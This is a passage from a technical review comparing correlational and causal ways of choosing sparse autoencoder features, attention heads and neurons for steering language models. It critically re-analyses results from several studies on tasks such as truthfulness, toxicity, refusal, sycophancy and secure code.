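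| Model | Gradient estimate as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | Ablations whose sign the gradient predicted | Ablations whose sign the probe predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The first column covers steering at the last token of the prompt, where the probe typically predicted an effect 22 to 36 times as large as the gradient estimate. Sampling error does not explain this gap. When Guo and colleagues simulated the case where the two were equal and the probe coefficients were noisy, the median share was between 7% and 23%.

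They also steered features by a small amount in 380 combinations of feature and task. In every combination, the real effect was closer to the gradient estimate than to the probe coefficient. This is weak evidence for the gradient estimate, because a gradient by definition describes the effect of a very small step. The median change in the answer's probability was less than 0.1%.

The ablations are a harder test because they remove a feature's activity completely. Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as a miss, so the probe's 17% to 35% can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from a coin toss. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change whenever a feature was inactive there. When the probe and the gradient estimate both predicted a non-negligible effect of ablation, their signs agreed in 217 of 331 cases. The probe therefore contains some information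 about the sign, but a researcher who relied on it would often push the behaviour the wrong way.

The gradient also predicted the size of the effect better than the probe did. The average correlation between predicted and real changes within a task ranged from 0.57 to 0.97 for the gradient and from −0.05 to 0.42 for the probe.

A probe that reads every token does not solve the problem. When Guo and colleagues averaged each feature's activity over the whole prompt, the share of cases in which the edit left the probe's prediction unchanged fell from 9–53% to at most 2%. But the predictions were still typically several times larger than the gradient estimates, and the signs disagreed in 16–54% of cases.

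### Which features the scores select

For choosing features, the order of the predictions matters more than their size. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked how often each score's top-ranked candidate had the largest steering effect per unit of displacement. They repeated this for several steering distances, measured either in standard deviations of the feature's score or as multiples of its highest observed activity.

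| Steering distance | Importance test | Probe coefficient | Gradient estimate | Random choice (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 4 | 2 | 28 | 3.3 |
| 1 × highest activity | 3 | 1 | 16 | 3.3 |
| 5 × highest activity | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.3 |

Neither correlational score did noticeably better than chance at any distance. The gradient estimate was perfect for small steps but only slightly better than chance at five times the highest activity. At that distance, it differed from the real effect by more than half its own size for 65% to 74% of the features from the importance test. A researcher who plans to steer this strongly should therefore measure the effect at the intended strength.

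Guo and colleagues then selected sets of up to ten features per task and ablated them on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by gradient estimate had larger absolute effects than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe coefficient in all 28 combinations. They also had larger absolute effects than sets chosen by the difference of class means in 24 combinations and by the importance test in 23.

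The gradient's average advantage over correlation was 0.95 standard deviations of the answer's log-probability. Most of this came from Gemma 2 9B, where the advantage was 2.03; in the other models it was between 0.19 and 0.40. On Gemma 2 2B, the importance test's sets had larger effects than the gradient's, by 0.21 on average. Over all four models, the 95% interval for the gradient's advantage over the importance test ran from −0.18 to 1.44, so the experiment does not establish which is better.

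The comparison also favours the gradient estimate because its selection rule accounted for the signs of effects, which has little to do with finding strong features. Guo and colleagues chose the gradient-based set to maximise the absolute value of the summed effects, so its members tend to push the answer in the same direction. The correlation rule ignored signs and could combine features that raise the answer's probability with others that lower it. Suppose five features each raise the log-probability by 0.2 when ablated and five others each lower it by 0.2. Ablating either group would change the log-probability by about 1, but ablating all ten features would barely change it. A correlational ranking that used signs might have done better.

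A large absolute effect can also be an unwanted one. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that the importance test ranked first left the probability at 0.353, although it changed the activations four times as much as ablating the feature ranked 23rd. Ablating the 23rd feature raised the probability to 0.403. The gradient estimate closely predicted both changes. But anyone who chose this feature for its large effect and ablated it to make the model forget the fact would have made the right answer more likely. (Guo and colleagues picked this example to illustrate their argument, so it is not evidence of how often such cases occur.)

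### Input scores and output scores

A gradient estimate needs a specific output to measure, such as the log-probability of "Turkish", but open-ended steering often has no single right answer. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) proposed scores that need no labelled examples of the concept.

For each feature, they apply the model's final normalisation to its decoder direction, then multiply the result by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. This technique, the logit lens, gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The 20 highest-scoring tokens form a list $\ell$, which they treat as a description of the feature. A feature concerned with hair, for example, might have "hair", "Hair" and "hairs" on its list.

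The input score measures whether the same tokens activate the feature. Arad and colleagues collect between 20 and 100 sentences on which the feature is strongly active and take the most activating token from each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the score is

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model produce a token on the list. They run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activity by ten times the largest activity of any feature on that prompt. Let $\ell^*$ be the token on the list that the model ranks highest, $r$ its rank, $p$ its probability and $|\mathcal{V}|$ the size of the vocabulary. Then

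$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r(\ell^*)}{|\mathcal{V}|}\Big)\,p(\ell^*), \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Gemma 2's vocabulary contains about 256,000 tokens, so the bracketed term is almost exactly 1 for any token the model is likely to produce. The output score is therefore close to the increase in the probability of the most likely listed token. The score is causal because it comes from altering the feature, though Arad and colleagues measure it on only one prompt and at one strength.

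Among 100 random features scored in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, those in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores close to zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. Few features scored high on both, and steering with those that did often produced associated words instead of the expected one. For instance, steering with a feature whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses".

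Two of their examples show how differently such features can behave. A layer-8 feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it did nothing at low strength, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair, but at high strength the output again became repetitive.

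Amplifying the "primary" feature clearly changed the text, even though its output score is low. The score is low because "school" is not among the five highest-scoring tokens that the paper prints for the feature, all of which are forms of "primary", and presumably not among the other fifteen. A low output score therefore means that a feature does not promote the tokens on its own list. This may happen more often in early layers, because more layers follow that can turn the feature into something else.

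### How much filtering by output score helps

Arad and colleagues steered with each feature on 50 short prompts, generated up to 20 tokens per prompt, and counted how many tokens from the feature's list appeared. Without filtering, each text contained an average of between 0.5 and 0.6 of these tokens. When they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average rose to between 1.1 and 1.4. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by about 0.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

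Some of this gain comes from avoiding early layers. Features in roughly the last 40% of layers already averaged about 0.8 without filtering. The test is also partly circular, because the same tokens define both success and the output score. A feature that makes the model output "hair" after one prompt will probably do so after others.

The evaluation on AxBench, a benchmark for comparing steering methods, is less circular. Another language model rates each response, and the score combines concept, instruction-following and fluency on the same 0-to-2 scale that Yang and colleagues use. Arad and colleagues tested features from two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The table compares their results with some that AxBench's creators reported, including those for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning.

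| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features, as the benchmark's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse features, Arad and colleagues' run without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain from filtering as two- to threefold, but this compares their filtered result with the benchmark's published one. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the score rose by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the gain did not come from feature selection, because their unfiltered run had already beaten the published result. They suggest this may be because they sampled different instructions or because the rating model is unstable.

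Filtering also removes concepts from the average, because AxBench pairs each concept with a particular feature. The filtered score covers only concepts whose features passed the filter, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover the full set. Filtering is useful for choosing which features to try, but less helpful to someone who needs to steer towards a concept whose feature it has removed.

### Change in token confidence

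Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, proposed a causal score that does not use a list of expected tokens. They amplify one feature and measure how much the probabilities of the model's likeliest next tokens change. If $\mathcal{I}_k$ contains the $k$ likeliest tokens and $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$, their measure is

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{I}_k} \log p_j, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k^{\text{steered}} - C_k^{\text{unsteered}}$$

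Wang and colleagues rank features by the absolute value of $\Delta C_k$. A higher $C_k$ usually means greater confidence, because when one token takes most of the probability, the others become very unlikely and their negative logarithms raise the average. For example, if the two likeliest tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, $C_2$ is about 1.04. If steering changes these to 0.9 and 0.05, it rises to 1.55. Wang and colleagues say that a lower value means greater confidence, but this mistake does not affect the ranking, which ignores the sign.

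They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models and steered with 100 concepts for each autoencoder. These are the average steering scores, on the same scale from 0 to 2:

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report that their criterion improved steering by 52.52% over the output score. The averages in the table imply smaller gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. The higher figure may be an average of the percentage gains for individual autoencoders, which would give heavy weight to those that scored very low under the output-score method.

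The selection procedure may also have inflated the result. Wang and colleagues divided the ranked features into groups, tested how well each group steered, and kept the best group for each autoencoder. Because they chose each group by its steering score, some of that score will be luck. They used the same number of features for both methods, which makes the comparison fairer but does not remove this problem.

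It is also unclear why the criterion should work. A feature that makes the model repeat one word forever would change token confidence a lot, and so would one that promotes an unrelated concept. The criterion mainly excludes features that do almost nothing. That may be enough on this benchmark, where the concept describes the feature itself, but a researcher targeting a particular behaviour would still need to check the direction of the effect.

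The same experiments tested whether features that are easy to describe are also good for steering. A language model wrote a description of each feature from passages that activated it, then used the description to predict which other passages would activate it. Autoencoders whose features scored higher on this test of interpretability also tended to steer better, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.30. This means that for two of the 90 autoencoders picked at random, the one with the higher score steers better about 65% of the time.

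Wang and colleagues then compared interpretability with the percentage gain from feature selection and found essentially no relationship (τ = −0.07, 95% interval −0.20 to 0.07). They take this as evidence that interpretability is irrelevant for the most effective features. But an autoencoder that steers well before selection has less room for a large percentage gain, so this result does not establish whether interpretable features still steer better after selection.

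### Selection from activity in 2026

The strongest recent evidence for choosing sparse features by their activity comes from Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026). They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users had tagged each post with topics such as "baseball". They measured the share of each post's tokens at which each feature was active, and used it to predict the post's tags. They scored each pair of feature and tag with a version of F1, which is high only if the feature is active on most posts with the tag and on few others. After dropping features with an output score below 0.001, they kept the 50 best pairs.

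With labels from several of the forums, steering the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with these features scored about as well on AxBench as the LoRA baseline, but below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen then left out the output score and selected features by activity alone. Performance fell only modestly, and the features still steered better than randomly chosen ones. This surprised them because a correlation does not guarantee an effect.

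This is evidence against the view that every useful selection needs a causal filter, but the conditions were favourable. Jørgensen and Hansen looked for the features and tags that matched best, instead of starting with a concept and looking for a feature to control it. Prompting also scored higher with their labels than with the usual ones, which suggests that these concepts were easier for the model to write about. They had tuned the selection procedure using steering results on one of the two layers and seven of the forums, so causal information influenced the method, though not the choice of individual features.

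Topics may be a special case too. A feature that is active throughout posts about baseball probably signals to later layers that the text is about baseball, and such text usually stays on that topic. A feature that detects a topic could therefore also promote it, whereas a feature that detects hallucinations need not cause them. This would also explain why the result does not contradict the finding of Guo and colleagues, who measured changes in the probability of one particular answer.

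Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, also found that features chosen by activity can steer a model. They tested four correlational scores on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B. On a detoxification task, steering with the selected features raised Llama's success rate from 63% to between 72% and 81%, depending on which score was used.

The highest-ranked features were not always the best combination. Liu and colleagues kept the top 50, replaced the next 50 with a random sample from ranks 51 to 150, and repeated this 32 times. A few of these 32 sets steered better than the original top 100. Luck could explain this, but so could the fact that sparse autoencoders often split one concept across several similar features, some of which may rank low even though they steer well. When Liu and colleagues added features whose decoder directions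 resembled those of the top-ranked ones, success rates rose in all 24 comparisons, though most gains were small (median 1.2 percentage points, maximum 4.5).

However, a similar decoder direction does not guarantee a similar role. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a toy model in which the true concepts were known, and matched each of 22 concepts to the feature with the closest direction. In a well-trained autoencoder, two of the 22 matched features were never active when their concept was present, so ablating them had no effect. In a deliberately poor autoencoder, this was true of 17.

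Some features that failed the ablation test could still steer the model. The toy model sometimes stored two concepts as opposite directions. Because a sparse feature's activity cannot be negative, the feature was active for only one of the two concepts, but subtracting its direction promoted the other. Bal also checked GPT-2 small, but only seven of 83 concepts had a close match there, and one of those matches was inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

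A feature with a large causal effect may still be unsuitable for steering. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from Gemma 2 2B, each in many contexts, and recorded how all the logits changed. Few features changed the logits in one consistent direction. Features associated with facts, such as which country a city is in, typically had effects spread over several directions. Features associated with copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt had mostly scattered effects.

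One would expect this of a feature that helps with copying. If the word to copy is "enlarged" in one prompt and "georgia" in another, removing the feature should lower a different logit each time. Ablation would give the feature a high score on both prompts if the score measures the correct answer's logit. But adding the feature would not reliably promote any particular word. Hoang and colleagues removed features but did not amplify them in this analysis, so the implication for steering is indirect. Still, the result suggests testing a candidate feature on several varied prompts, since a single neutral prompt such as "In my experience," cannot show whether its effect is consistent.

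## What happens when attention heads are chosen by probe accuracy or by causal effect?

Attention heads allow a more direct comparison of the two rankings than sparse features do. A model has only about a thousand heads, so researchers can rank them all by both probe accuracy and causal effect, steer the top heads from each ranking in the same way, and see which set changes the behaviour more. In most of these experiments, the correlational method is inference-time intervention, which popularised steering the heads with the highest probe accuracy.

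### The original recipe

*Inference-Time Intervention* starts from a gap between what a model represents and what it writes. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, probes on the activations of LLaMA 7B were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's answers. If some heads contain information about truth that the model does not use, shifting their activations might make the answers more truthful.

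The recipe pairs each question with its true and false answers, which gives 5,918 labelled examples, and records every head's output at the last token. It then trains one probe per head on four fifths of the examples and scores it on the rest. The best head reached 83.3%, while many others stayed near 50%. The method keeps the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes and shifts each one's output at every generated token:

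$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is a direction of length 1, taken either from the probe's weights or from the difference between the average outputs on true and false answers. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction, so $\alpha$ is measured in standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 15$, the output moves by 6. The best values of $K$ and $\alpha$ come from trial and error.

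Steering raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Strong steering can also make a model evasive, and "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so the benchmark measures informativeness as well. The result shows that one can steer a model through heads with accurate probes, but testing whether the ranking helped requires steering other heads in the same way.

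### Patching against probes on long responses

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* for behaviours that spread over a whole response. They wrote 50 pairs of prompts for each of three tasks. In the refusal task, the aim is to make the model refuse harmless requests, and a pair might be "Instructions to plant a flower" and "Instructions to plant a bomb". In the sycophancy task, the user shares a haiku and says they love it or hate it, and the aim is to make the model more critical of a poem the user loves. In the third task, the aim is to make the model answer in verse when the prompt asks for prose.

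Let $x$ be the original prompt and $r$ the model's response to it, and let $x'$ and $r'$ be the contrasting prompt and response. The method, generative causal mediation, patches head $h$ from the run on $x'$ into the run on $x$ and computes

$$s_h = \log P(r' \mid x,\ h \leftarrow h(x')) - \log P(r \mid x,\ h \leftarrow h(x'))$$

At this stage, the model assigns probabilities to two fixed responses rather than generating text, and the score adds up the effect over all their tokens. The formula doesn't subtract the value without patching, but that value is the same for every head, so leaving it in doesn't change the ranking.

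Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared this ranking with four other ways of selecting heads: the gradient estimate of the same score, zero ablation of each head, probe accuracy as in inference-time intervention, and random choice. They tested three models, Qwen1.5 14B, OLMo 2 13B and SOLAR 10.7B, with three steering methods. The first adds a multiple of the average difference between the contrasting and original prompts. The second overwrites the head's output with a multiple of its average on the contrasting prompts. The third, ReFT, trains an edit to produce the desired responses.

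For each combination, they tried ten strengths and twelve shares of heads (each whole percentage from 1% to 10%, then 50% and 100%), making 16,200 experiments in total. Another language model judged the responses, and a response counted as a success only if it got full marks for the target behaviour, relevance and fluency. The table shows success rates averaged over all strengths, shares of heads, models and tasks.

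| Steering method | Patching | Gradient estimate | Probe accuracy | Random | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the average difference | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Overwriting with the average | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| ReFT | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| All three | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The gradient estimate did as well as real patching with a small fraction of the compute. Patching beat probes overall, but nearly all of its lead came from the first steering method. With the other two, the lead was 0.02 or 0.03.

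Heads chosen by patching did better than heads chosen by probes in 18 of the 27 combinations of model, task and steering method, worse in 6 and equally well in 3. In some of those 6, they did much worse. On the verse task with overwriting, probe-chosen heads averaged 0.45 on Qwen and 0.33 on SOLAR, while patching-chosen heads averaged 0.20 and 0.13. This is odd because patching is itself a form of overwriting, so one might expect its ranking to suit that method best.

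Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report a p-value of about $10^{-43}$ for the advantage of patching over probes. Their test treats 3,240 settings as independent, although every setting for a task uses the same 50 prompts. A sign test on the 24 combinations that were not ties gives p ≈ 0.02, but these are not fully independent either, because they share models and prompts. I think this is decent evidence for patching with the most common steering method, and weak evidence for patching with other methods.

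The probes may also have had too little data. If they used the same 50 pairs, each probe's accuracy came from about 20 held-out examples. Telling verse from prose is easy, so many heads could have tied at 100%, leaving their order arbitrary.

Zero ablation beat both random choice and probes when steering added the average difference, but overall it did no better than random choice. A plausible reason is that a head that signals danger does little on a request about planting a flower, so zeroing it changes almost nothing and the head scores low. Patching in the head's output from the request about a bomb shows its effect. Zero ablation instead selects heads that the ordinary response depends on, and overwriting those with a constant may damage the text.

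A selection does well on these averages if it works across many settings, but a researcher needs only one good setting. The averages also understate the differences between rankings, because at 100% every ranking selects the same heads. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also looked for the best setting with at most 10% of heads. With the first steering method, causal selections succeeded on 94% to 100% of prompts in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, and on 64% in the ninth, refusal in SOLAR. They list best settings only for the causal selections.

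All of these success rates were measured on the same 50 prompts per task used to compute the rankings and steering vectors. On other datasets, the best causal selections succeeded on roughly 40% to 80% of prompts for refusal, 20% to 80% for verse and only 10% to 30% for sycophancy.

### Strength, number of heads and steering everything

As Sankaranarayanan and colleagues raised the steering strength or the number of heads, success rose, levelled off and then fell. The turning point depended on the task. Sycophancy was so easy to change on the original prompts that steering a random 3% of heads could succeed every time, so this task is weak evidence about which ranking is better. The verse task was much harder, and steering worked in fewer settings.

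Steering every head at the natural strength, a factor of 1, sometimes worked as well as steering a selected few at a higher one. It also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only slightly, whereas steering the smallest effective sets of heads tended to lower them most. This may be because adding the average difference to every head changes the network's activations about as much as changing the prompt would. When only a few heads are steered, their outputs have to shift several times further than normal to achieve the same effect, which gives later layers unfamiliar inputs.

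Steering every head sometimes made responses less fluent or less relevant, much as editing every head did in Zeng and colleagues' work on system prompts. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest that selection may matter more for harder goals, such as controlling several behaviours at once, but they did not test this.

### Secure code

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, tried to stop Llama 3.1 8B from writing Python code with security flaws. They collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable programs covering five types of flaw. For each type, they trained a probe on each attention head's average output over the program. They then zeroed heads one at a time and measured the change in the model's preference for the safe program over the vulnerable one.

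The two rankings were almost unrelated. For every flaw type, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and causal effect was at most 0.072 in absolute value, and the head with the strongest causal effect ranked between about 65th and 250th by probe accuracy.

This result is weaker evidence against probes than it seems, for two reasons. First, Yan and Yao ablated only the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, out of 1,024. If the other 768 have little effect, probe accuracy is a useful filter even though it cannot rank the heads it selects. Second, they correlated probe accuracy with the signed effect, and a probe is equally accurate whether a head promotes safe or vulnerable code. If the heads with the most accurate probes all had strong effects, half in each direction, the signed correlation could be zero even though every strong head had an accurate probe.

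Yan and Yao next steered the top heads from each ranking along the difference of class means. A static analyser checked each program for the flaw, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the program worked correctly. Their joint score is the share of correct programs multiplied by the share without a detected flaw. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Flaw type | Vulnerable: unsteered | Vulnerable: probe-chosen | Vulnerable: causally chosen | Joint score: unsteered | Joint score: probe-chosen | Joint score: causally chosen |
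|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 | 34.3 | 27.1 | 48.9 | 50.6 | 39.6 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 | 52.9 | 17.6 | 40.7 | 42.4 | 64.6 |
| Code injection | 51.0 | 45.1 | 33.3 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 6.5 |
| Certificate validation | 5.9 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 38.8 | 49.8 | 56.0 |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7 | 23.5 | 19.6 | 20.8 | 54.0 | 44.1 |
| Average | 41.9 | 33.1 | 21.1 | 32.3 | 42.2 | 42.2 |

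Steering causally chosen heads cut the vulnerability rate by 20.8 percentage points on average, compared with 8.8 for probe-chosen heads. (Yan and Yao report a gap of 14.6 points in their introduction, but their table of results gives 12.0.) Causally chosen heads gave the lower rate for every flaw type, although steering either set of heads slightly raised the rate for certificate validation. More than half of the average gap comes from cross-site scripting. For certificate validation and unsafe deserialisation, the two sets differ by only one or two programs out of 51.

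The two sets of heads had the same average joint score, and probe-chosen heads did better on three of the five flaw types. Causally chosen heads suppressed more flaws but broke more programs. Average correctness fell from 57.7% to 51.6% with causally chosen heads and rose to 63.7% with probe-chosen ones. The causal ranking measured only the preference for safe over vulnerable code, so it did not select for heads that preserve correctness.

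The joint score only approximates the share of programs that are both safe and correct. If half the programs are correct and half are vulnerable, the score is 25%, but the actual share could be anything from 0% to 50%, depending on how many of the correct programs are vulnerable.

Two features of the experiment further weaken the comparison. First, Yan and Yao chose the number of heads and the strength separately for each method and flaw type, using the joint score on the test questions themselves. The two selections therefore often ran at different strengths, and each had twenty chances to score well by luck on 51 or 70 questions. Second, the causal method selected heads from the probe's shortlist, so the experiment compares probes alone with probes followed by ablation. Yan and Yao say that random heads had no effect but give no figures.

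Yan and Yao tried to restore the lost correctness by adding a second steering vector, which separates correct from incorrect programs, at heads ranked by their causal effect on correctness. The average joint score rose to 57.9. For unsafe deserialisation, the share of vulnerable programs fell to zero and correctness reached 94.1%. Choosing the settings on separate data lowered the average only to 55.0, so most of the gain is not due to chance. But Yan and Yao did not test the second vector at probe-chosen heads, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on the causal ranking. On path traversal, the method also scored lower than the unsteered model.

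### Mathematics and the first word of an answer

The worst result for probe-chosen heads comes from COMPASS, in which Dutta and colleagues tried to improve answers to mathematics problems. They told the model to answer directly, without working, and labelled each problem by whether the answer was right. For every head, they computed the difference between its average outputs on the two groups at the last token of the prompt. Steering the eight heads with the most accurate probes lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, from 40.8% to 23.6%. (Their main table puts the unsteered accuracy at 42.4%.)

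Intervening on heads chosen by probe accuracy lowered task accuracy in eight of nine combinations of three models and three datasets, and the average fell from 66.1% to 47.7%. The exception was Llama on GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems, where accuracy rose from 66.8% to 73.8%.

The labels record whether the model succeeded, so a probe could reach high accuracy by detecting which problems are easy. Making the model represent a hard problem as easy would not help it find the answer.

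COMPASS keeps the same steering directions but chooses heads by what their directions do to the first word of the answer. Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the distributions of the first generated token over problems the model got right and wrong. If $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, the target direction is

$$u = W_U^\top (p_+ - p_-)$$

A head's score is how far one unit of steering moves the residual stream along that direction:

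$$s_h = u \cdot (W_{O,h}\,\sigma_h\theta_h)$$

In Llama, right answers tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total milk collected, we need to…", and wrong ones with a dollar sign. A head therefore scores highly if its steering vector makes the model more likely to open with "To". After that opening, the model usually works through the problem in a few lines, despite the instruction to answer directly.

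With eight heads chosen this way, accuracy rose in all nine combinations, to an average of 80.0%. On GSM8K, Llama reached 83.7%, about what it gets when asked to reason step by step. Steering only the best head still gave 75.1%, and reversing the direction at the selected heads lowered accuracy well below the unsteered level. The improvement seems to come from getting the model to show its working, which is useful but narrower than the control that the term "correctness direction" suggests.

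Like direct logit attribution, this score ignores everything later layers do, and it never measures the result of an edit. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot compare heads at different depths. They therefore choose heads only from a band of late layers, and use 300 separate problems to pick the band and the strength.

This restriction makes the comparison with probes hard to interpret. The probe ranking could select heads anywhere in the network, including early layers, where a large shift propagates through all later layers. The lowest strength Dutta and colleagues tried with the probe ranking was 8 standard deviations. A strength near zero would have left accuracy roughly unchanged, so losses this large at the best strength tested suggest that the range started too high for those heads. A fairer test would apply the probe ranking within the same late layers and include lower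 strengths.

On MATH-500, Llama's accuracy was 40.8% without steering, 41.1% with steering on eight random heads from the late layers, and 45.0% with steering on the selected heads. The choice of heads therefore matters beyond their being in late layers, though the gain over random heads is only about 20 problems.

### Is the linear probe the problem?

Part of the trouble may be that a probe measures whether a head contains information about toxicity, and a head can contain that information without doing much to produce toxic words. In *Locus*, Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) rank heads by how strongly they write the relevant words. They collect words associated with a property, such as "stupid" and "idiot" for toxicity, and look up the directions in the residual stream that promote them. A head's score is the share of its output that a combination of up to 50 of these directions can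 reconstruct. Computing the score requires recorded activations and the model's weights, but no interventions.

They compared this selection with the same number of probe-chosen heads in three models, on toxicity, film review sentiment and sycophancy. Their full method, which also confines the steering vector to the word directions, did better than probe-chosen heads in eight of nine cases. Selecting heads by the new score without that restriction did better in seven. Steering probe-chosen heads raised toxicity in two models, from 0.241 to 0.332 in DeepSeek 7B and from 0.132 to 0.145 in Llama 8B.

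However, much of the advantage may come from stronger steering. Tallini and colleagues scaled up their own vectors to match the total size of an edit to every layer, but used the published strengths for the probe method. In Mistral 7B, their head selection cut toxicity from 0.237 to 0.003, while probe-chosen heads cut it to 0.102. But their selection also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 7.2 to 13.0, compared with 8.1 for the probe-chosen heads.

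A better correlational score can also help. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the linear probe with a small network for each head that compresses the head's output into a short sequence of discrete codes. Training pushes the codes for truthful and untruthful answers apart, and the method then ranks heads by how well their codes distinguish the two on held-out examples.

In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the top 48 heads selected by Zhan and colleagues hardly overlapped with those selected by linear probes. Without steering, the model scored 40.2% on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Steering the linear probes' heads lowered the score to 24.5%, while steering Zhan and colleagues' heads raised it to 44.4%. They describe this as an improvement of 81.5%, which is relative to the score with linear-probe steering, and the gain over the unsteered model is 4.2 percentage points.

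They suspect that linear probes failed here because newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their inputs. This can't fully explain the failure, since linear-probe steering also slightly lowered the score of Llama 2 13B Chat, which has ordinary attention.

A poor result for linear probes therefore doesn't show that every correlational ranking is poor. But the better ranking takes more compute than simpler correlational scores. Training takes about 50 seconds per head, or 14 hours for 1,024 heads one after another. Patching each of those heads on 300 prompts would take under an hour at 100 runs per second, and the gradient estimate would take seconds.

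## What do tests on individual neurons show?

A model has hundreds of times as many neurons as attention heads, so researchers have usually ranked neurons by correlation and altered only some of them to check the ranking.

Some early tests used image classifiers. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues scored units by class selectivity, which is high if a unit is much more active for one class of image than for the others. A unit's selectivity did not predict well how much accuracy the network lost when they deleted that unit. Zhou, Sun and colleagues confirmed this for overall accuracy in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), but found that selectivity did predict the damage to individual classes. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, losing one class completely lowers overall accuracy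 by at most 0.1 percentage points, so a selective unit can look unimportant if researchers measure only overall accuracy.

Correlation did better in *Identifying and controlling important neurons in neural machine translation* (2019), by Bau, Belinkov and colleagues. They ranked neurons by how closely their activity matched that of neurons in separately trained translation models, on the theory that different models learn the same important signals. Erasing the top neurons harmed translation much more than erasing the bottom ones. The ranking therefore found neurons that mattered for translation in general, but changing one property of the output, such as its tense, requires a more specific ranking.

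### Neurons that encode grammar and neurons that change it

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) tested three such rankings on a multilingual version of BERT. Their "neurons" are the 768 dimensions of the vector the model passes between layers for each word. They studied grammatical attributes, such as tense, number and gender, in nine languages.

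The linear ranking orders neurons by the size of their weights in a linear probe. The Gaussian ranking uses a probe that assumes bell-shaped activity, and repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves the probe's predictions. The third ranking, which Antverg and Belinkov introduced, needs no probe. If $q_i(z)$ is neuron $i$'s average activity on words with label $z$, its score is

$$r_i = \sum_{z,z'} |q_i(z) - q_i(z')|$$

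For an attribute with two labels, this gives the same order as the absolute difference of class means. The study compares how well each ranking finds neurons for reading an attribute with how well it finds neurons for changing it. It does not compare correlational rankings with a causal one, since all three rankings are correlational.

Earlier studies evaluated a ranking by training a probe on its top $k$ neurons, usually the same type of probe that produced the ranking. High accuracy could come from a good ranking or just a good probe. To separate the two, Antverg and Belinkov tested three rankings, each with two types of probe, and added reversed and random orders for comparison. In almost half of 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, all three rankings beat random order, which beat all the reversed rankings.

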